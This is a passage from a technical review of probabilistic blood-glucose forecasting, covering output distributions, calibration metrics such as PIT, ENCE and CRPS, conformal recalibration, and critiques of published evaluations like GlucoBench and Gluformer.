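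The mixture's score comes from a different formula, and the paper doesn't state its units. The units probably match, since the same network and data produced both scores. If they didn't, a difference in scale of only 2.3 times would explain the whole gap. Even if the units match, calling the result six times better is meaningless, because changing the units adds the same constant to both scores, which changes their ratio. For example, if a σ of 0.70 corresponds to 20 mg/dL, the scores in mg/dL would be about −43 and −53.

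*GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark of Gluformer and other methods on five public datasets, gives more reason for caution. Gluformer's log-likelihoods ranged from −1.07 to −2.50, while ARIMA, linear regression and three other methods all scored between −9.1 and −10.6. The methods differed far less in calibration. On one dataset, Gluformer's log-likelihood was about eight higher than ARIMA's, but its calibration error was worse, at 0.14 against 0.10.

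The simpler methods' log-likelihoods also change too little between datasets. Linear regression had a median RMSE of 5.26 mg/dL on one dataset and 13.60 on another, an increase that should lower the log-likelihood by roughly 11 over 12 readings. It fell by 0.95, about what one reading would give. The benchmark defines its likelihood over the whole hour, so its scores for Gluformer and the simpler methods may well be on different scales. Those scores therefore don't give a second confirmation that glucose forecasts need a mixture.

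### Other output distributions and their costs

Several kinds of output can replace the normal curve. The table shows the chance of a low that each would predict in the eating example, where the true chance is about 17%. The first three have the same mean and variance as the true distribution, and the rest are assumed to have learned that distribution perfectly.

| Output | Numbers per forecast time | Chance of a reading below 70 |
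|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 2 | 9% |
| t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom | 3 | 7% |
| Log-normal curve | 2 | 7% |
| Nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% | 9 | 14% |
| Mixture of two normal curves | 5 | 17% |
| A probability for each whole number from 40 to 400 | 361 | 17% |

A t-distribution's heavy tails help when a forecast is occasionally far off in either direction, but the curve is still symmetrical with one peak. At the same variance, it has less probability in the shoulders than the normal curve and more in the centre and far tails, so here it gives an even lower chance of a reading below 70. Tan and McBeth use a t-distribution in their evidential networks and note that its loss is much more complicated. They also add a penalty that requires a reference value for the spread, which they base on the highest glucose in their data. Their evidential transformer identified lows better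 than a Gaussian ridge regression, but ridge regression is a simple linear method and its forecasts were less accurate, so the result doesn't show that the t-distribution's shape helped.

It takes less work to transform the output by training an ordinary Gaussian head on the logarithm of glucose, which rules out negative values and produces a long upper tail. σ then describes relative error, so a σ of 0.2 means an error of roughly 20%. Converting the predicted mean back to mg/dL gives the median glucose rather than the mean, which in the earlier log-normal example is 96 rather than 100. The distribution always skews upwards, so this method would make the forecast worse if the real risk were a long tail of low readings.

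Quantile outputs don't assume a shape for the distribution. The 10% quantile is the value that a reading has a 10% chance of falling below. A network learns it from a loss that penalises each mg/dL a reading falls below the predicted quantile nine times as heavily as each mg/dL a reading lies above it. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues predict glucose quantiles with a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines an LSTM with attention layers.

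In the eating example, the 10% quantile is 60 and the 20% quantile is about 83. Linear interpolation between them gives a 14% chance of a reading below 70. The chance of a reading below 54 lies beyond the lowest quantile, so it is known only to be less than 10%. Many general-purpose forecasting models have this limit. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 of them only at the nine levels from 10% to 90%, because those are the levels they all support. A developer can add a 1% quantile, but only one training reading in a hundred falls below it, so estimating it takes far more data. Separately learned quantiles can also cross, with the 10% value above the 20% value, and they don't provide a likelihood to compare with other models.

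Fox, Ang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Multi-Output Forecasting*, instead predicted a probability for each of a set of discrete glucose values. These probabilities can represent a distribution of any shape, but the standard loss for such outputs ignores the order of the values. When the reading is 70, it penalizes putting the probability at 71 as much as putting it at 300. The group then used only the most probable value as the forecast. In the eating example, that forecast would be 110 and would omit the possible low.

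Mixtures handle the eating example best, but likelihood training still causes problems. One component can collapse onto a few training readings while the others cover the rest. The developer also has to choose the number of components, and a component can learn a rare outcome only if the training data contain enough examples of it. In Gluformer, computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, and training took 16 hours on one graphics card, which is practical. Displaying the forecast is harder, because the mixture in the eating example has the same mean (100) and σ (22.4) as the single normal curve. An app that shows only those two numbers leaves out the separate outcomes the mixture predicts.

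### The chance of a low at any time in the next hour

All of these outputs can describe glucose at one moment, but a person deciding whether to go for a run wants to know whether they will go low at any time before they get back. A forecast for 60 minutes from now isn't enough to tell. If the forecast is 80 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 100 mg/dL at 60 minutes, with a σ of 10 mg/dL at both times, the chance of a low is 16% at 30 minutes and 0.1% at 60 minutes.

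Forecasting every five minutes doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a network gives a 5% chance of a reading below 70 at each of the next 12 readings, and that each of these probabilities is exactly right. If the same 5% of possible futures are low throughout the hour, the chance of at least one low is 5%. If the 12 readings were independent, it would be

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

and if no possible future contained more than one low reading, it would be 60%. Real glucose changes gradually, so a low at 30 minutes makes a low at 35 minutes much more likely, and the answer will usually be well below 46%. Finding it requires the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of readings. So does the chance that glucose stays low for 15 minutes. A σ for each time step can't supply either figure, however well calibrated it is.

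A model can keep the normal curves and also predict the correlations between the readings. For 12 readings, it would output 12 means, 12 variances and 66 correlations, or 90 numbers instead of 24.

Another approach is to generate whole glucose curves. Fox and colleagues distinguish recursive forecasting, which uses each predicted value to predict the next, from multi-output forecasting, which predicts all the values at once. Recursive forecasting represents how each value depends on the one before, but an early error affects every later prediction. Multi-output forecasting avoids this problem but may miss the dependence between values. They tried networks that pass information from each output to the next, and networks that predict the coefficients of a smooth curve through the next half hour. Combining the two designs reduced the average percentage error from 5.31% for the baseline to 4.87%.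 Fox and colleagues scored only the most probable curve, so they showed that the forecast curves were more accurate but didn't test the predicted probability of low glucose.

To estimate that probability, a program has to draw a random value from each predicted distribution, feed it back into the model, and repeat until it has a complete curve. It then generates many such curves and counts how many go below 70. With 1,000 curves and a true chance of 5%, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. *GluFormer*, which is a different model from Gluformer, suits this method because it predicts glucose values one after another. It was trained on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 people with no known diabetes, so its curves would need to be checked against data from people who take insulin before anyone relied on the lows it predicts for them.

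Gluformer's mixture captures some of the dependence between readings. All 12 readings in a run share one set of predicted means, so a sampled curve can follow the "didn't eat" scenario for the whole hour. Within a run, though, the errors are independent. If a run predicts a steady 85 mg/dL with a σ of 10, the chance of a low is 6.7% at each reading but 56% at some point in the hour. The sampled curves jump up and down far more than glucose does, so the predicted chance of a low could be right for each reading but much too high for the hour.

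## What calibration means, how it is measured and how it can be repaired

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Developers test this by comparing many held-out forecasts with the readings that followed. Whether the mean, σ or shape of the predicted distribution is wrong, readings fall in some parts of it more or less often than the forecast implies.

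### Coverage and the probability integral transform

The simplest check is coverage, meaning that a 90% interval should contain about 90% of the readings. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extend this to every level, so that 10% of readings should fall below the model's 10% quantile, 25% below its 25% quantile, and so on.

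The probability integral transform (PIT) covers all these levels with one number per forecast. It is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual reading. For a normal forecast,

$$\text{PIT} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*. After a forecast of 95 mg/dL with a σ of 8, a reading of 103 has a PIT of 0.84 and a reading of 79 has a PIT of 0.02.

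If the predicted distributions are right, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. In a histogram of these values, a U shape usually means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope points to a biased mean (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). If every σ is half the correct size, about 26% of PIT values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 26% in the highest. If every σ is twice the correct size, each of those tenths holds only 0.5%.

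### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. To draw one, a developer picks several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, and calculates the band for each level around every held-out forecast. The horizontal axis shows the stated level, and the vertical axis shows the share of readings that fall inside the band. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

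| Stated band | Observed, σ half the correct size | Observed, σ twice the correct size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% |
| 80% | 48% | 99% |
| 95% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The overconfident model's curve lies below the diagonal and the underconfident model's curve lies above it.

Kuleshov and colleagues plot quantiles instead of central bands. For the same overconfident model, 26% of readings fall below the 10% quantile and 74% below the 90% quantile, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Unlike a plot of central bands, this plot also shows which side the misses are on. In the earlier example of a person who may or may not eat, it would show that nearly all the misses were low.

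To summarise the plot in one number, Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps between stated and observed shares. In *GlucoBench*, Sergazinov and colleagues calculate this error for each of the 12 forecast times in the hour and report the average. The error depends on how many levels the developer picks. If σ is half the correct size, the error is 0.11 for nine levels from 10% to 90%, and 0.25 for 19 levels from 5% to 95%.

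### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg/dL during half of the day and 24 mg/dL during the other half. Four models predict the same means, so they all have an RMSE of 17.9 mg/dL, but they set σ differently.

| How the model sets σ | Correlation of σ with error size | Readings in the 95% band | Average width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, 8 or 24 | 0.51 | 95% | 63 mg/dL |
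| Always 20 | none | 95% | 78 mg/dL |
| Half the correct size, 4 or 12 | 0.51 | 67% | 31 mg/dL |
| 8 or 24 at random | 0 | 85% | 63 mg/dL |

These models are equally accurate. The first and third also have the same correlation, while the first and second have the same 95% coverage. The model with a fixed σ covers nearly 100% of readings in the calm half of the day and 90% in the other half, which averages to 95%. Its σ can't be used to rank forecasts because it is the same for all of them.

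The width column measures sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible without losing calibration. Narrow distributions alone don't make a forecast good, as the third model shows. Even coverage and average width together can mislead. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two doctors estimate recovery times when 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells everyone "up to four years". The other tells a random quarter of patients that they will recover immediately and the rest "up to five years". Both are right for 60% of patients, but the second doctor's intervals average 3.75 years instead of four.

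A σ unrelated to the true spread can pass the coverage test at every level. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) assigned each forecast a random σ and then applied the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues. The reliability diagram was almost perfect because bands that were too wide offset bands that were too narrow.

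Levi and colleagues propose sorting the forecasts by σ, dividing them into equal groups, and comparing each group's RMSE with its typical σ. The average gap between the two, as a share of σ, is the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). For the four models above, it is 0%, 11%, 100% and 75%. A constant σ of 17.9 would also have an ENCE of 0%, so Levi and colleagues recommend also reporting how much σ varies.

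### What the NLL and the CRPS add

A scoring rule penalizes each forecast based on its predicted distribution and the actual reading. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one, so a developer can't gain by making σ larger or smaller than it should be. The NLL is proper, so developers can also use it to score forecasts on held-out data.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is also proper. It compares the model's cumulative curve *F*, which gives the probability of a value at or below each glucose level, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual reading:

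$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

For a normal forecast with *z* = (*y* − μ)/σ, this equals

$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The CRPS is in mg/dL, and for a forecast with no spread it is simply the absolute error. A developer can therefore compare a probabilistic model with one that outputs a single number.

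| How the model sets σ | Average NLL | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, 8 or 24 | 4.05 | 9.0 mg/dL |
| Always 20 | 4.31 | 9.8 mg/dL |
| Half the correct size, 4 or 12 | 4.85 | 9.8 mg/dL |
| 8 or 24 at random | 4.94 | 10.1 mg/dL |

Both scores are best for the correct σ. The NLL penalizes the overconfident model much more than the fixed σ, while the CRPS is about the same for both. The difference comes from large misses. If the reading is 55 after a forecast of 95, the NLL is 5.4 for a σ of 25 and 15.5 for a σ of 8, while the CRPS rises only from 27 to 35 mg/dL. Gneiting and colleagues regard the CRPS as more robust for this reason, since a few extreme readings can dominate an average NLL. For glucose, though, those extreme readings may be the ones that matter.

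Gneiting and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated forecasters whose 90% intervals all contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes. The ideal forecaster used all the available information, while another ignored current conditions and always issued the long-run distribution. Their PIT histograms were almost equally flat, but the CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the other.

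A proper score depends on both the quality of σ and the accuracy of the mean, so it can improve even when σ gets worse. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared a range of calibration measures and found that they often gave conflicting results on whether the same correction had helped. They warn that a developer could pick whichever measure gives the most favourable result. They consider ENCE one of the two most dependable measures, but *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) reports that outliers distort it and that it depends on the number of groups. A reliability diagram together with a proper score is harder to manipulate than any of these measures alone.

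### Average and conditional calibration

Suppose a person's glucose is below 70 mg/dL for 5% of the time. For forecasts made during those lows, the 95% band contains 70% of the later readings. For all other forecasts it contains 96.3%. The overall coverage is

$$0.05 \times 70\% + 0.95 \times 96.3\% \approx 95\%$$

The model is calibrated on average, but when the person's glucose is already low, three in ten readings fall outside its 95% band. Conditional calibration means that the probabilities are also right within groups of forecasts, such as those made when glucose is low.

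Calibration requirements differ in how finely they divide the forecasts, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) ranks them by strength. An even spread of PIT values is among the weakest requirements and the easiest to check. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the model issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have that distribution. This is nearly impossible to check for a continuous quantity, because a model seldom issues exactly the same distribution twice.

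The problem is manageable for a yes-or-no event, such as a reading below 70 mg/dL half an hour from now. A developer can collect all the forecasts that gave this event a chance of about 10% and count how often it happened. For a single threshold, this test is as strong as auto-calibration.

There is also a mathematical limit. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), a method that guaranteed correct coverage for every possible input, without assumptions about the data, would have to produce intervals of infinite average width. Developers can still check a limited number of groups that matter to patients:

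| Group | What the overall average could hide |
|---|---|
| Each patient | Bands that are too wide for steady patients and too narrow for volatile ones |
| Glucose when the forecast is made | Bands that are too narrow during lows |
| Nights, and the hours after meals | Good coverage overnight making up for missed rises after meals |
| Horizon | A correct σ at 30 minutes and one that is too small at 60 |
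| Sensor type | A σ that fits one sensor's noise but not another's |

Coverage estimates from small groups of readings are uncertain. Someone whose glucose is low for 4% of a ten-day test has about 115 low readings, but these may come from a dozen episodes, so one bad night could change the coverage by several percentage points.

### Grouping by the outcome misleads

The groups in the table depend only on what is known when the model makes the forecast. Testing the model only on readings that turned out low would make even perfect forecasts look bad.

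If 1,000 forecasts of 100 mg/dL with a σ of 15 all give the correct distribution, about 23 of the readings will be below 70. The 95% band starts at 70.6, so it excludes all of them, and coverage during lows is 0% even though the forecasts are correct. This happens because selecting low readings selects the occasions when glucose happened to end up far below its expected value.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can reverse their ranking. In a simulation, they compared a perfect forecast with an "extremist" one that added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that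 forecasters judged only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of such events. A developer whose glucose forecasts were judged only on lows could improve the score by lowering every forecast.

A fair test groups occasions by the forecast, for instance all those on which the model gave at least a 20% chance of a low. Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted proper scores, which emphasise extreme values but still use every forecast. One such score limits the CRPS integral to glucose levels below 70 mg/dL. Counting the lows a model missed is still useful, provided the developer also counts the false warnings.

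### Three ways to repair σ

All three repairs use a calibration set, which is held-out data that the developer uses neither to train the network nor for the final test. A real set would contain thousands of readings, but nine are enough to show the arithmetic. For each one, the developer divides the forecast error by σ:

$$-2.6,\; -1.9,\; -1.2,\; -0.6,\; -0.1,\; 0.4,\; 1.0,\; 1.5,\; 2.4$$

#### Multiplying σ by a constant

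Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by the same number, *s*, chosen to minimise the NLL on the calibration set. The best *s*² is the average of the squared values above, by the same calculation as for a single learned variance. That average is 2.37 here, so *s* is 1.54. A σ of 8 mg/dL becomes 12.3, and the 80% band around a forecast of 95 widens from 85–105 to 79–111.

For a network that located objects in road scenes, scaling factors of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced the ENCE for the four box coordinates from 12.6–25.4% to 4.7–8.4%. The method leaves the means and the ranking of the forecasts unchanged. It guarantees only that σ has the right overall size on the calibration set. If the errors aren't normal, the bands can still have the wrong coverage.

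A single constant can't correct σ in groups that need different corrections. In the example with 70% coverage during lows, σ would have to be about 1.9 times as large for those forecasts if the errors are normally distributed. Applying that factor to every forecast would raise coverage outside lows to 99.99%. A developer could use a separate constant for lows, because the current glucose level is known when the forecast is made, but would need enough low episodes to estimate it.

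#### Relabelling the probabilities

The method of Kuleshov and colleagues corrects the probabilities directly. The developer calculates the PIT value of each calibration reading and, for each stated probability *p*, finds the share of PIT values at or below *p*. An increasing curve fitted to these shares then converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. In the example, two of the nine readings have a PIT below 0.10, so an app that would have shown a 10% chance of a low now shows 22%.

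This method can correct skew as well as width because it adjusts each part of the distribution separately. In tests of two types of model on eight public datasets, it reduced calibration error in 14 of 16 cases. With enough independent data from the same source, it guarantees correct coverage at every level on average. But Levi and colleagues' random σ passed the coverage test after this correction, so the guarantee doesn't make σ informative.

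#### Conformal intervals scaled by σ

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the ranking of past errors, without assuming a bell curve. The usual version, split conformal prediction, takes the absolute size of each value in the calibration set and sorts them:

$$0.1,\; 0.4,\; 0.6,\; 1.0,\; 1.2,\; 1.5,\; 1.9,\; 2.4,\; 2.6$$

For *n* values and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the method picks the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine values and 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 2.4. The interval is therefore the forecast plus or minus 2.4σ. Around a forecast of 95, it runs from 76 to 114 if σ is 8, and from 35 to 155 if σ is 25. If the developer skipped the division by σ, every interval would have the same width.

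The guarantee holds because the value of a new reading from the same source as the nine earlier ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This requires the readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If they are, the guarantee holds for any distribution and even for a poor σ, although a poor σ makes the intervals wider than necessary.

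Like the other repairs, this one guarantees coverage only on average. It also doesn't control how many misses fall above the interval and how many fall below. A developer who cares mainly about lows can rank (μ − *y*)/σ instead, which gives a lower limit for glucose.

### Why the guarantees weaken for glucose

Glucose readings are not exchangeable, because each one depends on those before it, and large forecast errors tend to come in runs. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) examines how much this dependence reduces coverage. In a simulation with a 90% target, the shortfall in coverage was roughly proportional to the length of time the errors stayed related, divided by the length of the calibration set. The paper also proves a bound of this kind for a broad class of series. If forecast errors stay related for three hours and the calibration set covers two weeks,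 this ratio is under 1%, so dependence alone should reduce coverage only slightly.

That result concerns the expected coverage, but the coverage in any given week can differ a lot from it. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive its standard error. With *n* calibration readings, *m* test readings and independent errors, it is

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

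If CGM readings were independent, the coverage of a 95% interval calibrated on two weeks of data and tested on the next week would have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If dependence leaves the equivalent of only one independent reading an hour, the standard deviation rises to 2.1 points, and 91% coverage in the test week would not be strong evidence of a fault. Zhai and colleagues estimate the actual standard deviation by dividing the calibration data into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them.

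Barber and Pananjady's bound is useful mainly when the series behaves the same way throughout, but glucose patterns change when people fall ill, start exercising or switch insulin. If forecast errors grow by half after calibration, a band that used to contain 95% of readings contains about 81%. None of the three repairs can correct for this until new data arrive.

For new patients, the number of people in the calibration set matters more than the number of readings. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) calibrated intervals for the movement of surgical instruments on videos of six patients and tested them on four others. Over 20 reshuffles, the intervals for movement length had an average coverage of 59.5%, close to the 60% target. But the standard deviation was 12 percentage points, so coverage on any one split could be far from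 the target.

In the same study, the instrument's direction and distance each had a 60% interval, but both intervals contained their true values at once only 31% of the time. Dividing the permitted error rate between the two intervals raised joint coverage to 59%. By the same rule, keeping all 12 glucose readings in an hour inside their bands with 95% probability would require a band of about 99.6% for each reading.

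### Methods that adjust over time

Researchers have developed several conformal methods for time series. Barber and Pananjady mention some that rearrange whole blocks of readings, some that give past errors different weights, and a family by Gibbs and Candès that updates the interval as outcomes arrive. In its basic form, adaptive conformal inference changes the error rate it aims for after each reading:

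$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here α is the desired miss rate, and miss is 1 if the reading fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses γ, which controls how fast the working rate adjusts. With α at 5% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises the rate by 0.05 points, so 19 hits cancel one miss. Over a long enough period the share of misses approaches 5% even if the person's habits change, and the readings don't have to be exchangeable.

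This suits glucose better than a fixed calibration set, but the guarantee still holds only on average over time. On a quiet night, many readings fall inside the intervals, so the intervals shrink and may be narrowest just before breakfast, when errors are about to grow. The outcome of a 30-minute forecast is also unknown until 30 minutes later, and by then a CGM that reads every five minutes has triggered several more forecasts.

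## What tests on patient data have found

The best learned spreads have been close to calibrated on average when tested on later readings from patients who also supplied training data. There is less evidence for new patients, and it is more mixed. There is hardly any for low glucose. Very little of the evidence overall concerns a plain Gaussian output head.

### Direct tests of a Gaussian output head

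The simplest test is to train a network with a Gaussian output head and count how many new glucose readings fall inside its bands. A limited search of the literature found only one such count, in Meijner and Persson's 2017 thesis, where 80% of the readings from four patients fell inside the one-σ band. Martinsson and colleagues did not publish one for their 2019 network.

*A Simple Modeling Framework For Prediction In The Human Glucose-Insulin System* (2019) describes a physiological model, rather than a neural network, that also outputs a mean and a variance. Its developers fitted it to one week of data from each of three patients and forecast the next three weeks. A large share of the measurements fell inside the predicted intervals, but three patients are too few to show how often such a model fails.

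Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues compared their network with two earlier probabilistic networks that output glucose ranges for the OhioT1DM patients, and reported that neither earlier study had measured the quality of its ranges.

### Later readings from known patients

Tan and McBeth published the most detailed calibration results for individual glucose networks in March 2026. They used HUPA-UCM, a public dataset from 25 people with type 1 diabetes who wore FreeStyle Libre 2 sensors for at least two weeks. They trained on the first 60% of each person's record, used the next 20% to choose settings and tested on the last 20%, so every test patient had supplied training data. The networks received three hours of glucose, bolus insulin and carbohydrate records, plus one other signal, such as heart rate.

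Their calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage, so 0.03 means that the bands were off by three percentage points on average. They also report the rank correlation between σ and the size of the error, which depends only on the order of the values. These are the results with heart rate as the extra signal:

| Method | Calibration error, 30 min | Calibration error, 60 min | σ–error correlation, 30 min | σ–error correlation, 60 min |
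|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential transformer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Two other evidential networks | 0.04–0.05 | 0.02 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Three dropout networks | 0.07–0.10 | 0.14–0.21 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

These errors can be converted into errors in σ by assuming that a forecast is normal and has the right mean but the wrong width. An average gap of 0.03 then corresponds to a σ about 10% too small or too large. By this conversion, the dropout networks' σ was 20–27% too small at 30 minutes and 35–50% too small at 60. The ridge regression, a linear method, gave bands that were too wide.

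The result for the evidential transformer is good, and it remained good when Tan and McBeth replaced heart rate with step counts, calories burned or basal insulin. The calibration error never exceeded 0.03. But all the tests used data from the same 25 people over the same days, so the repeats show only that the choice of the fourth input made little difference.

Tan and McBeth didn't test a Gaussian head, so their comparison doesn't show that evidential outputs are better than one. Their evidential networks learned a spread from the training errors, as a Gaussian head does. Their dropout networks left out noise in the outcome, so they were expected to be overconfident. The missing noise also explains why the gap grew with the horizon. More can happen to a person's glucose in an hour than in half an hour, but the disagreement between repeated dropout runs doesn't necessarily grow at the same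 rate. Adding a variance output to the dropout networks, as Kendall and Gal did for images, would have made the comparison fairer.

#### What the correlation of 0.68 may include

The networks forecast glucose every five minutes up to the horizon, and errors grow the further ahead they forecast. Tan and McBeth don't say whether they pooled these forecast times when they calculated the correlation. If they did, part of the 0.68 reflects this growth in error rather than any ability to detect when glucose is harder to predict.

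A σ that depends only on the forecast time, growing in proportion to it from 5 to 30 minutes, would give a pooled rank correlation of about 0.52 if σ were correct and the errors were normal. The ridge regression scored a similar 0.48, and its σ should hardly depend on the input when there are tens of thousands of training examples. The evidential networks did clearly better, so their σ probably does respond to the patient's situation. A wearer looking at a series of 30-minute forecasts would still need the correlation for that horizon alone.

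Pooling would also affect the calibration error. Bands that are too wide at 5 minutes can offset bands that are too narrow at 30.

#### The earlier evidential network

The evidential glucose network whose bands Tan and McBeth criticise comes from a 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu's team trained it on OhioT1DM and two private datasets from Imperial College London, and also split each record by time. According to Tan and McBeth, the paper includes no measure of calibration and no comparison with another uncertainty method.

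Zhu and colleagues based their bands on only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, multiplied by a single factor. No single factor can correct every band, because the epistemic share of the total variance in an evidential network is 1/(1 + ν). The share is a half when ν is 1 and a seventh when ν is 6, so a factor that gives the right width in the first case gives a band only about half as wide as it should be in the second. The bands might still have had the right coverage on average, but nobody can tell without a count of the readings that fell inside them.

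#### A transformer that predicts quantiles

Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues trained their Temporal Fusion Transformer to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of glucose up to an hour ahead. The range between the 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of readings. They used the OhioT1DM dataset, which covers 12 people, and the WARIFA dataset, which has a year of sensor readings from each of 29 people in Gran Canaria.

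They report a normalised quantile loss for each of the three quantiles, which is twice the total loss divided by the total glucose, but they don't report how many readings fell inside the 80% band. They interpret a low loss as low uncertainty. But the loss falls when forecasts become more accurate, so it doesn't show by itself whether the band has the right width.

Comparing the three losses gives some indication of whether the band has the right width. If the errors are normal and the quantiles are correct, the losses for the 10% and 90% quantiles are each 44% of the loss for the median. All three losses are equal if the band has no width.

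| Best model on | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Outer losses as a share of the median's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARIFA | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 53% and 58% |
| OhioT1DM | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 86% and 87% |

The WARIFA shares could mean that the bands were somewhat too narrow or that the errors had heavier tails than a normal curve. These explanations account less easily for the OhioT1DM shares. If the errors were normal and every band was too narrow by the same factor, the band meant to hold 80% of readings held only about 12%. Bands that were much too wide would also raise the shares, but the group's own examples suggest the bands were too narrow. The 12% figure is estimated from three averages, and a direct count could give a different figure.

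Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues report that the width of the predicted band regularly failed to match the accuracy of individual forecasts on OhioT1DM. In one example, the network predicted with a very narrow band that glucose would rise above 180 mg/dL, and it didn't. Someone who trusted that forecast might have taken insulin and had their glucose fall too low. In another example, the forecast was fairly accurate but the band was wider. The researchers judge the OhioT1DM model unsuitable for real use.

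Elsewhere they describe the two models as similarly reliable, arguing that the OhioT1DM losses are about three times as large but cover three times as many readings per forecast. That reasoning fails because their formula divides by total glucose, so tripling the number of readings triples both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the result unchanged.

The bands may be narrow because the models memorised their training data. The best OhioT1DM model had 4.8 million weights and was trained on about 74,000 sequences, most of which overlapped heavily. Memorisation can make quantile outputs collapse onto the median, just as it makes a predicted variance collapse towards zero.

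The better WARIFA results come from an easier test. The group cut each record into sequences of 100 readings, each starting one reading later than the one before, so neighbouring sequences share 99 readings. It then randomly divided each three-month period into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. If the split assigned sequences individually, each test sequence had an 84% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set.

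Adding the month as an input reduced the 60-minute RMSE from 24.2 to 19.8 mg/dL. The group attributes this to seasonal patterns, but the network may instead have seen readings from the same hours during training. It already received the patient's identity, the day of the month and the hour, so in a record that lasts one year, adding the month identifies a single hour in that patient's record. A test on a later year would show which explanation is right.

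### GlucoBench and patients the network has never seen

*GlucoBench* is the main source of results for both known and new patients. Sergazinov and colleagues set aside about 10% of the people in each of five public datasets. From everyone else's data, they kept the last 16 hours for testing and the 16 hours before that for choosing settings. They repeated this with two random choices of people and trained each neural network from ten random starts per choice.

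The table shows Gluformer's calibration error, the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed shares at several levels. Each dataset is named after the first author listed on the study that published it.

| Dataset | People after cleaning | Error, known patients | Error, new patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broll | 5 with type 2 diabetes | 0.05 | 0.11 | 107% worse |
| Colás | 201, some with type 2, others without diabetes | 0.14 | 0.10 | 30% better |
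| Dubosson | 7 with type 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 84% worse |
| Hall | 56, some with type 2, others without diabetes | 0.05 | 0.06 | 9% worse |
| Weinstock | 192 with type 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 6% worse |

The percentages come from unrounded errors. The errors are not in percentage points, and an error of 0.05 is less impressive than it looks. With nine levels from 10% to 90%, a normal forecast with the right mean has an error of 0.05 if its σ is about 35% too small or 50% too large, and 0.14 if its σ is about 55% too small. With 19 levels, the same errors would correspond to a σ about 25% and 40% too small, respectively.

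Chance also contributes to these errors. In the Broll dataset, the test on known patients covers four people for 16 hours each, or 64 hours. If the glucose data amount to one independent reading an hour, a perfectly calibrated model would still score about 0.03 with nine levels and 0.05 with 19. Gluformer's 0.05 on this dataset is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with a σ that is far from correct.

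A 16-hour window may include only one night or two meals. It may also supply the history the network needs to make a forecast. Gluformer's tuned settings used 8 to 12 hours of history, depending on the dataset. If that history had to fit inside the window, the test scored only the last 4 to 8 hours of each person's record.

#### What changes with new patients

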